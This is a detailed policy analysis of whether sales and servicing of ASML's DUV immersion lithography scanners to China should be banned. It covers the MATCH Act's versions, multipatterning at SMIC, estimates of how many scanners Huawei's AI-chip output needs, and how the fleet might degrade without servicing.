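# Should sales and servicing of DUV immersion lithography machines to China be banned outright?

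## What can China buy and have serviced today, and what would a ban change?

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto the silicon wafers from which chips are cut. Chip factories, or fabs, pass every wafer through scanners dozens of times, at least once for each patterned layer of the chip. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and none may go to China. Chinese fabs depend instead on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners and buy nearly all of them from ASML of the Netherlands. Since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted this trade in stages. As of December 2026, the US Congress is preparing to attach a much broader measure, the MATCH Act, to its annual defence bill.

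### How the machines differ, and who makes them

Inside a scanner, light shines through a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. A lens shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and projects it onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. The mask and wafer slide in opposite directions until the pattern fills a field about the size of a postage stamp. The wafer then moves to the next field. Other machines develop the resist, etch the pattern into the wafer and deposit new material on top. The wafer then returns to the scanner for its next layer.

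The finest pattern that one exposure can print follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating lines, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. A DUV immersion scanner uses 193 nm light and keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA from about 0.93 to 1.35. With k₁ near 0.27, that gives a half-pitch of about 38 nm. A standard EUV scanner uses 13.5 nm light at an NA of 0.33 and reaches about 13 nm. EUV scanners are much harder to build because air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors.

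Chinese chipmakers make features smaller than 38 nm through multipatterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser exposures or process steps. This makes overlay, how accurately a scanner aligns each pattern with the one before it, especially important. Export rules classify immersion scanners by their overlay, measured in nanometres.

ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners and ships about 90 percent of immersion scanners. Nikon of Japan ships most of the rest. Two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The light sources for its DUV machines come largely from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, which matters for the legal argument below. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that news reports about the bill usually mention alongside ASML, makes the coating and developing machines that stand beside scanners, as well as etching and deposition tools, but it does not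 make scanners.

### The rules from 2019 to 2024

The first restriction concerned ASML's licence to ship an EUV scanner to China, reportedly for SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. The Dutch government let the licence lapse in 2019 after the first Trump administration lobbied against the sale.

In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, so exporters needed a licence to send the company goods under US jurisdiction. The department would deny licences by default only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Immersion scanners did not fit that description because they also make older chips, and the Dutch-built machines were mostly outside US jurisdiction anyway.

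The Biden administration switched from restricting named companies to setting technical thresholds. Its rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence for American equipment going to any Chinese fab that makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below with non-planar transistors, DRAM memory at 18 nm half-pitch or less, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. They also restricted the work Americans could do for such fabs. American toolmakers lost business immediately, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling.

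In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan, whose terms the three governments never published. From 23 July 2023 Japan required licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment, with simpler treatment for 42 friendly destinations that do not include China. The Dutch rule, which took effect on 1 September, covers immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, and software and technology for them. ASML specifies 1.4 nm for its NXT:2000i and 1.6 nm for the older NXT:1980Di, so the rule covers the first but not the second. Around the turn of the year the Dutch government also revoked part of a licence under which ASML was still shipping the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

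Washington then restricted the older generation. US export law normally covers a foreign-made machine bound for China only if controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value, which is called the de minimis threshold. In October 2023 the Commerce Department cut that threshold to zero for scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm if they were bound for an advanced fab, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring them under US law. The change applied to ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Many in the Netherlands disliked Washington licensing Dutch exports, and from 7 September 2024 the Dutch government required its own licence for both models, so ASML now applies in The Hague.

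The last round, on 2 December 2024, brought in the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which gives the United States jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant built with either, even when the goods have no American parts. The 2024 version also covers chipmaking tools that contain a chip made with American technology. Almost every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment, so almost every modern tool is covered. But the Commerce Department exempted some countries from the new rule, including the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act would put that exemption at risk.

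### What is open today

No Chinese buyer can get an EUV scanner. The NXT:2000i and its successors need a Dutch licence, and ASML has told investors that it does not expect to get one for Chinese customers, so in practice no one in China can buy these models. Only Chinese fabs that make older generations of chips can get the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and they need a licence. Immersion models with an overlay looser than 2.40 nm fall outside both rounds of Dutch export controls, as do non-immersion DUV machines.

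The trade therefore remains large. Van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, described ASML's immersion exports in April as only partly curbed. That month John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as the autumn, and urged the administration to curb the sales (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*, 2026).

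For servicing, the supplier's nationality matters more than the machine's model. An American toolmaker such as Applied Materials or Lam Research faces two barriers at an advanced Chinese fab. Its parts, software and technical data are under US jurisdiction and need a licence. The company is also a "US person", a legal category that covers American citizens, permanent residents and firms organised under US law. Since October 2022, US persons have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved are entirely foreign.

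Dutch and Japanese laws have no equivalent of the US-person rule. They control what crosses the border, so a spare part or a software update may need a licence, but an engineer's work on a machine already in China generally does not. Within weeks of the October 2022 rule, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later the Commerce Department excluded individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in allied countries. The remaining restriction depends mostly on the employer, so a Lam Research technician cannot enter some fabs that an ASML technician can.

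ASML's technicians in China are unlikely to be Dutch. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire Chinese engineers locally for their service offices. The article also gives the case for closing the gap between US and allied controls: Washington restricted its own companies on the assumption that allies would follow, and the allies did so only in part.

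### The MATCH Act, clause by clause

The bill's backers want parity too. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026), they want to put ASML and Tokyo Electron under the tougher curbs that their American competitors already face. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the first text on 2 April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), has four main parts.

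The bill would replace today's fab-by-fab test with a licence requirement and a policy of denial for every destination in China. The equipment covered includes all DUV immersion machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so the overlay thresholds of 1.50 and 2.40 nm would no longer matter. A fab making chips for washing machines would lose access to new immersion scanners, as would SMIC's most advanced plant. The only exemption is for existing fabs owned by companies from outside China, such as the South Korean memory makers with plants there.

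A second set of controls applies to facilities. It covers any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, as well as five companies regardless of what they make: SMIC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The operative clause names only Huawei and Hua Hong, and includes the other three by reference to a defence law from the end of 2022. The controls also cover Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, affiliates and joint-venture partners. For all of these, the restriction applies to scanners and any other item that is or can be made subject to US export rules. The bill includes foreign products with any controlled American content, or with a chip presumed to come from American technology, so very little equipment would be exempt.

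American officials would have 150 days from enactment to persuade allied governments to adopt matching controls. They could extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete and verifiable steps. They would also have to certify that the delay served national security despite the risk that Chinese buyers would stockpile machines in the meantime.

If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction to that country's equipment. It could use the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) and a zero threshold for American content, which would cover equipment with any American content at all. It could also forbid the use of American parts, such as Cymer's light sources, in scanners bound for China. Once the ally adopted equivalent controls, Washington could lift its own. It would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally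 had weakened its rules.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which Pete Ricketts introduced on 13 April with one other Republican and two Democrats, has the same structure but puts more weight on diplomacy. Officials would have to certify for each holdout country that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially harm US security. Under the Senate text, a foreign tool could also come off the control list if chipmakers outside China were indifferent between it and its Chinese equivalent, or preferred the Chinese one, and Chinese output met 75 percent of demand from the countries that the bill targets. Immersion scanners stay on the list by name, so this test would matter mainly for other tools.

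### How the versions treat servicing

All the congressional texts define servicing the same way, and very broadly. The definition covers both remote and on-site work, including installation, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and sharing good maintenance practice. The texts differ in what they would do about servicing.

| Version | Time for allies to act | Servicing |
|---|---|---|
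| House bill, 2 April 2026 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Licence required, policy of denial |
| Senate bill, 13 April 2026 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Licence required, policy of denial |
| House committee substitute, 20 April 2026 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Licence required, no stated policy of denial |
| House defence-bill amendment, 16 June 2026 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Licence required, no stated policy of denial |
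| December compromise, as reported | 150 days | US licence required in place of a ban |

Within three weeks, Baumgartner himself offered a softer version of his bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), when the House Foreign Affairs Committee took it up. It replaces the export ban with a "presumption of denial", which leaves room for exceptions, and requires a licence for servicing without telling officials to refuse it. How they would judge servicing applications is unclear. A later clause obliges them to certify that these applications "are reviewed under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that the preceding clause sets for exports, or only that Washington and its allies must treat applications alike. ASML's service business in China could depend on which reading the Commerce Department chose.

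The substitute also no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, although a Huawei fab making advanced chips would still qualify because of those chips. It replaces the phrase about all DUV immersion machines with codes from the US control list, and strikes one technical parameter from the code for lithography equipment. That parameter appears to be the overlay threshold. If so, the substitute still covers every immersion scanner, but its wording makes this less obvious. A new clause protects American companies by providing that nothing in the act directs officials to impose controls that the allies do not match in practice.

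The substitute is also more explicit about enforcement. Commerce would write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties for breach. It could also act against service engineers, not just exporters, under General Prohibition Ten. This existing rule bars anyone from servicing an item they know was exported in violation of US law.

In June Baumgartner offered much the same text as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the longer deadline and the plain servicing licence. It adds that officials should consult allies when drawing up the equipment list. It also lets officials file their certifications to Congress confidentially, which might spare an allied government some embarrassment at home.

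The December terms combine the Senate's shorter deadline with the House's less strict approach to servicing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that allies would get 150 days and that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas earlier drafts banned such servicing outright. Faisal writes for a small technology site and does not say where the terms come from, so these details deserve some caution, though they fit the direction of the House texts since April.

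### Where the bill stands

The committee sent the MATCH Act to the full House on 22 April (TrendForce, *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, 2026). The annual defence bill then became the means of passing it, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. By mid-July, senators had moved to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in their version, and Beijing objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill that month over its cost and the war with Iran. The full House had passed its own version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

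A spy scandal that touched Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shifted political opinion on chip exports to China in November, and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limiting them (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The Dutch government called the US bill's reach over ASML unacceptable (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Five other EU governments backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026).

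The last important holdout in Congress was Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He signalled support for the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal adds that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the combined defence package, which could appear within days. The MATCH Act is not yet law.

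By mid-July the Trump administration had not said publicly whether it supported the bill. The year before, the White House had backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove a different chip-export measure from the defence package. That suggests some reluctance to let Congress set export rules, though the earlier measure concerned AI chips, not the machines that make them.

The president's view matters because the bill would move decisions from his administration to Congress. The Commerce Department can now tighten or loosen equipment rules without asking Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* argues that the act would write the five companies and the DUV ban into law, so relaxing either would require a new law. That is true of the Senate bill as introduced, which has no expiry date, but the House versions lapse after five years. If the reported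 compromise on servicing survives, the department would also keep much of its discretion, because it could refuse every application from ASML or approve most of them without another vote in Congress.

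## How much do new machines add to China's output of advanced chips?

China has enough immersion scanners for now. By a rough calculation, about a dozen could print all the AI processors that Huawei, the country's leading designer of such chips, is likely to produce in 2026. ASML shipped about 90 to China in 2024 alone. Scarce memory and poor yields limit Huawei's production more than a lack of scanners does, so a ban on new sales would barely affect this year's output. A ban could matter much more by 2030, because the Chinese government reportedly wants to expand advanced chip production many times over, and the present fleet could hardly support that.

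### How multipatterning works

Pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. An immersion scanner's half-pitch limit of about 38 nm means that the smallest pitch it can print in one exposure is about 76 nm. The finest wires in SMIC's newest chips have a pitch of 32.5 nm. Printing them in one exposure would produce a blur, because the scanner's lens cannot gather the light that carries such fine detail.

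Fabs can get around this limit by splitting the layer between two masks. The scanner prints every second line, and the fab etches those lines into the wafer. The fab then applies fresh resist, and the scanner prints the missing lines in the gaps. Each exposure stays within the limit, but the second has to land exactly between the lines of the first. If it lands 3 nm to one side, one gap shrinks by 3 nm, and wires that end up too close can short-circuit.

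Self-aligned double patterning avoids much of that risk, because a single exposure fixes the position of all the lines:

1. The scanner prints temporary lines at a pitch of, say, 80 nm.
2. A deposition tool covers them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool strips the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it on the sides of the lines.
4. The fab removes the temporary lines. Each leaves two thin walls behind, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
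5. The walls act as a stencil for etching the layer underneath.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the walls in place of the temporary lines. This reduces a printed pitch of 130 nm to 32.5 nm.

The method makes only long parallel lines, so the wafer has to return to the scanner for exposures that cut them into separate wires. Each cut has to line up with a pattern finer than the scanner can print. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, estimates in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as much scanner time per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, which has EUV machines. Every added step can also spoil chips. If 20 extra steps each spoiled 1 percent of the remaining good chips, together they would spoil about 18 percent of the total.

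### What SMIC can make this way

SMIC shipped its first 7 nm-class chips in 2022. Its newest process, N+3, makes the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, according to *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) by TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner cut through the same chip and measured the pitch, or spacing, of the features in its layers. These measurements indicate how SMIC probably printed the layers.

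| Feature of N+3 | Pitch | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Lowest wires (M0) | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Next wires up (M1, M2) | 38 and 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Higher wires (M4 to M6) | 80–82 nm | Single exposure |

N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a process for which TSMC could buy any equipment it wanted. But N6 is several generations old, and TSMC reaches that density without quadruple patterning in the wires. Chips made on N+3 also use a lot of power. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while using less than a quarter of the electricity, though some of that gap is due to Huawei's core design.

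N+3 is therefore still a 7 nm-class process by density. Its 38 nm wire pitch is about as fine as double patterning allows, because it requires starting lines at a 76 nm pitch, which is about the finest a single exposure can print. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm-class N5 if SMIC used quadruple patterning on more layers, but this would cost more and leave less margin for error.

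Evidence on yield and cost is much weaker. AEI puts the cost of SMIC's 5 nm-class process at 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. Both numbers come from a news report of March 2025, nine months before TechInsights published its first N+3 teardown. A newer Tom's Hardware report puts the yield at about 20 percent for AI chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, although Cambricon might sell some of the rejects as lesser products. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that low yields rule out N+3 for large data-centre chips.

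A yield figure means little without the size of the chip, because a larger chip is more likely to have a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a research institute, the density of defects that lets 70 percent of small phone chips work would let only 12 percent of 800 mm² chips work. The same formula gives about 18 percent for the 665 mm² dies (single pieces of silicon) in Huawei's 2025 AI processor, the Ascend 910C, and about 35 percent for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. The 70 percent figure is an assumption, but the comparison suggests why Huawei moved to smaller dies. It may also explain how Huawei can use N+3 for the Ascend 950, as Epoch AI believes it does, despite the doubts at TechInsights.

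### The case for a countrywide ban

The best sales data come from *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party), which obtained figures from ASML and four other toolmakers. China bought 26 percent of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. After the Dutch government blocked the newer models, Chinese orders for them fell to zero, and orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. In *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), his written testimony, former White House official McGuire counts 90 immersion machines sold to China in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

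The NXT:1980i can print either 28 nm or 7 nm-class chips, and the rules allow its sale to fabs that make 28 nm chips. This rule works only if officials know what happens to a machine after delivery. Ball (2025), in testimony for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that Chinese buyers either stockpile these machines or divert them to more advanced production.

Buyers can also use a company that Washington has not yet listed. A single subsidiary of Shenzhen's state-asset agency owns three chipmakers that the House Select Committee on the CCP links to Huawei. The United States restricted one of them in December 2022 but the other two, SwaySure and PST, only in December 2024. Both were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. Sales by Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition tools, show a similar pattern. Between 2023 and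 2024, its revenue from Chinese companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while revenue from the wider group that Washington had restricted by early 2025 rose by $2 billion.

McGuire names further gaps. Some unlisted Huawei-linked fabs stand across the street from listed ones, and SMIC describes its new plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28 nm fabs, though McGuire believes they are working on much more advanced chips. SMIC is also licensing its two latest processes to Hua Hong on government orders, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Hua Hong is expected to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

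A countrywide rule would spare officials this investigation. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, takes EUV as its model and concludes that the most effective restrictions have kept equipment out of China altogether. The comparison is imperfect because no Chinese fab had an EUV scanner when the Dutch blocked the first one, whereas several hundred immersion scanners are already in the country.

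The sales figures also do not prove that most of the new scanners print advanced chips. They show who bought the machines but not what each one does today, and the committee did not look for illegal diversion. Ordinary expansion must account for some purchases. SMIC added 12-inch (300 mm) capacity for roughly 50,000 wafers in 2025, according to TrendForce, probably far more than its advanced lines grew. McGuire's proposal would restrict sales for ordinary expansion too. It would ban every tool that can process 300 mm wafers countrywide, partly because he fears that China will dominate the market for older chips.

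### How many scanners Huawei needs

AEI estimates what the machines could produce. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, and 70 percent of that is about 90. A scanner that handled 275 wafers an hour, every hour of the year, would make 2.4 million passes, each an exposure of one whole wafer. AEI concludes that 90 such machines could sustain several million 7 nm-class wafers a year. At 80 passes per wafer, they would produce 2.7 million, but only if they never stopped for maintenance or mask changes and did no other work.

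It is more useful to start from Huawei's target, which AEI cites as 1.6 million dies for 2026. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C, and at a yield of 20 percent, 16 of them work. Huawei would then need 100,000 wafers, which would take 8 million passes through a scanner. Three or four scanners could handle that at full use, or seven at half use.

The least certain figure is the number of passes. AEI counts more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm-class chip and says that a dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each, which could bring the total close to 120. But fabs can print the coarser layers on older, non-immersion scanners. The target may also be out of date. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, each with two dies. Most are the newer model, which has smaller dies, so at a 20 percent yield all 1.5 million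 would take about 128,000 wafers. Processing those wafers would require four to nine scanners at 80 passes per wafer, or six to thirteen at 120.

The same arithmetic can be applied to China's total capacity, but estimates of it vary widely. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts current output at fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month. China's goal is 100,000 within one to two years, and some of Nikkei's sources speak of another 500,000 by 2030. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), another SemiAnalysis study, forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 60,000 a month in 2026.

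| Production level | Wafers a year | Scanners at full use | Scanners at half use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's reported 2026 target | 100,000 | 3 | 7 |
| Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 128,000 | 4 | 9 |
| 20,000 wafers a month | 240,000 | 8 | 16 |
| 60,000 wafers a month | 720,000 | 24 | 48 |
| 100,000 wafers a month | 1.2 million | 40 | 80 |
| A further 500,000 a month | 6 million | 200 | 400 |

All rows assume 80 passes per wafer. Even at 60,000 wafers a month, making advanced logic chips would occupy only a small part of the scanner fleet. The other scanners must be printing memory and older chips, or be in storage. Patel and colleagues found that phone processors took a larger share of SMIC's advanced wafers than AI processors did, because small chips yield better and make more commercial sense.

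### What limits output now, and what might later

The tightest limit on China's output of AI processors today is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors in 2026, but only enough HBM for about 300,000. Huawei has since found ways around part of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million processors this year, half use slower memory, about 430,000 rely mainly on stockpiled foreign HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Huawei's total output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

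More scanners would not end that shortage soon. CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, could already make about 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month in 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to switch 30,000 of those to HBM by the end of 2026. To convert more, CXMT needs better yields and tools for etching vertical connections through the chips and stacking them. In the longer term, the ban could also slow memory production, because CXMT plans to expand and its new lines would need immersion scanners.

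SMIC can also raise its output without new scanners. If its yield rose from 20 to 40 percent, the same machines would produce twice as many working chips. Self-aligned patterning relies heavily on deposition and etching, so a shortage of those tools could stop a new production line even if its scanners were ready. McGuire doubts that China can make 5 nm-class chips in large quantities without EUV and advanced American etching and deposition equipment.

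A sales ban would start to limit China's output of advanced chips if the country came close to the production targets that Nikkei reported. To make 100,000 wafers a month, China would need 40 to 80 scanners, which it could in principle take from its 2024 purchases. Another 500,000 wafers a month would require 200 to 400 more, perhaps as many as China has now. Without imports or good Chinese-made scanners, it would have to move machines from making memory and older chips or give up much of the expansion. The ban would take effect on output sooner if China moved to finer processes, because each wafer would need more passes through the scanners. The same would happen if China had a better supply of memory. Epoch AI notes that SMIC's wafer output could become the bottleneck if Huawei paired more logic with each gigabyte.

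The best argument for acting now is that scanners last for decades, so if governments wait until China runs short, its fabs may already own the machines they need. There is little sign of a rush to buy at present. China's imports of chipmaking equipment were 7 percent lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, which SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) links to slower capacity expansion. The MATCH Act's waiting period for allies could prompt a rush.

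### Controlling machines by performance

AEI proposes a rule based on what a scanner can do, regardless of the buyer or the stated use. Regulators would set thresholds for measurable properties such as overlay, wavelength and lens aperture, and would normally refuse exports to anywhere in China of machines more capable than the thresholds allow. China could still buy less capable DUV machines. Officials would no longer have to judge a buyer's intentions, which they can rarely check inside China.

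AEI's proposal is a smaller change than it sounds, because the Dutch rules already sort scanners by overlay. In practice, it would drop the test of which fab is buying, which now matters only for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. AEI accepts that Chinese companies might then smuggle in components and assemble scanners themselves. AEI would eventually control vital parts too, but it puts complete machines first because they are much harder to build than to buy.

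Setting the threshold is harder. AEI does not suggest a number, and no overlay figure separates scanners for 28 nm chips from scanners for 7 nm-class chips, because the NXT:1980i prints both. If the threshold allowed the NXT:1980i, China could keep buying the machine that raises most of the present concern. Excluding it would also cut off makers of older chips, who would have few new immersion scanners left to buy because ASML has retired the NXT:1970i. For new ASML machines, a performance rule strict enough to work would therefore come close to the countrywide ban in the MATCH Act.

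## Would ending servicing disable the machines, or help China build its own?

A ban on sales alone would leave the scanners already in China running. Ending servicing as well would make them degrade, but probably more slowly than supporters of a ban expect, because Chinese engineers already do much of the servicing and could strip some machines for parts to repair others. The best-known forecast, that the fleet would degrade significantly within a year, depends on one expert's remark about how often ASML services its tools. Some people in the industry fear that Chinese engineers would learn from the abandoned scanners how to build their own. That could happen over many years, but Chinese firms can already take scanners apart and have not yet produced a competitive copy.

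### What keeps a scanner running

An immersion scanner keeps its overlay error within a few nanometres only if engineers constantly correct it. They expose test wafers, measure the errors and adjust the machine to cancel them. The errors return as parts warm up, wear or get dirty.

The light comes from a gas laser that can fire 6,000 pulses a second. Every pulse erodes the laser's electrodes a little, so engineers must refresh the gas and eventually replace the chamber that holds it. The projection lens lasts far longer, but its bottom surface touches the film of water, where a bubble or stray particle can spoil a chip. The stages that carry the wafer also lose precision with age. Software controls these parts and records readings from sensors throughout the machine. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, reports that even the fabs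 cannot see the machine data their scanners generate.

ChinaTalk describes servicing as constant work that ASML does with full-time staff at its customers' fabs. ASML's China president, Shen Bo, said in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) that customers often call at two or three in the morning. ASML then had more than 1,600 employees in mainland China, 12 warehousing and logistics centres and a repair centre.

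Chinese fabs can already do some of the servicing. At a training centre in Shanghai, ASML teaches customers' engineers as well as its own to troubleshoot and maintain DUV machines. Fabs also buy second-hand stages, sensors and optical parts, some from dismantled scanners abroad, and hire independent engineers to install and calibrate them. These engineers include former lithography specialists, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which cites the Financial Times.

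Lasers and lenses are harder to replace. Three foreign companies, Cymer, Gigaphoton of Japan and Coherent, hold more than 80 percent of the market for this type of laser, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The Chinese supplier, Beijing RSLaser, has a prototype for 90 nm- and 65 nm-class scanners, which is generations behind what an immersion scanner needs. Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of projection lenses, so a fab cut off from Zeiss would have to find a used lens.

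### How many machines there are

@lithos_graphein estimates that about 350 immersion scanners are operating in China, and together they are worth more than $25 billion. The American Enterprise Institute puts the number at "several hundred". Both figures are consistent with the sales record, which includes about 90 machines in 2024 alone.

A much larger figure, 1,400, from Shen's interview with TMTPost, covers every lithography and metrology machine that ASML expected to have installed in China by the end of 2023. Metrology machines only measure wafers, and many of the lithography machines are older types that do not use immersion. ASML does not publish a breakdown. Shen also gave 600 as the number of DUV machines ASML hoped to build each year for the whole world. A mistranslation turned this into a figure for China in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by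 2025*, which presumed that fewer than 600 of the 1,400 machines were for lithography.

### Would the fleet degrade within a year?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that servicing could extend the life of these machines to 30 years, and forecasts that ending it "would significantly degrade [China's] DUVi fleet in just a year". Its evidence is a statement by one unnamed semiconductor manufacturing expert that ASML's tools need maintenance by the company about every six months. The American Enterprise Institute gives the same interval.

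A six-month interval means a scanner would miss two services in a year. It does not show how badly the scanner would then perform, or whether someone else could do the work. CNAS describes the maintenance as something only ASML can provide, which is hard to reconcile with ASML's classes for its customers. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (April 2026) is more cautious. It says experts expect China to struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without servicing, but gives no date.

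ChinaTalk also mentions experts who think the tools would be inoperable within a year, but doubts that the fabs would stop running. If ASML left, the fabs could hire its local engineers at higher salaries, though some specialised jobs need people from the Netherlands or elsewhere. Parts would be a bigger problem than labour, and no one seems to know what would happen to the supply. Cymer and Gigaphoton, for example, might not be allowed to deliver lasers for machines that ASML could no longer service. Unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry because designs leak.

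Fabs have also had time to prepare. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, writes in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024) that Chinese chipmakers bought equipment and spare parts well ahead of need. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, expected purchases to fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought. The MATCH Act's waiting period would give fabs at least five more months to buy parts.

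The nearest precedent is YMTC, the flash memory maker. In October 2022, when new US rules came out, the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew their engineers from its fabs. Allen counts flash memory among the fields in which US controls reversed Chinese progress, though perhaps only temporarily. From 2019, before significant US controls applied to it, YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time on replacing American technology. Four years after the withdrawal, it is still one of China's two dominant memory makers. SMIC also lost American servicing at its advanced fabs in 2022, and it later developed its N+3 process.

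Neither case shows what would happen to scanners if servicing ended, because ASML could go on servicing its scanners at both companies. The American companies make tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Chinese suppliers are at or near the level that advanced chips require in etching and deposition, according to ChinaTalk, but they are far behind in lithography.

Without servicing, a scanner would probably lose accuracy long before it stopped working. It might then be too inaccurate for multipatterning but still good enough for the coarser layers of older chips. Fabs could move worn machines to that work and save the best machines and parts for advanced chips.

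If half of the remaining scanners went out of service every year, which is a harsh reading of the CNAS forecast, about 44 of 350 machines would be left after three years and 22 after four. By the estimates in the previous section, Huawei's AI processors for 2026 need no more than 13. Even then, China could keep making these processors at the 2026 rate for more than four years, though it could not expand production as planned.

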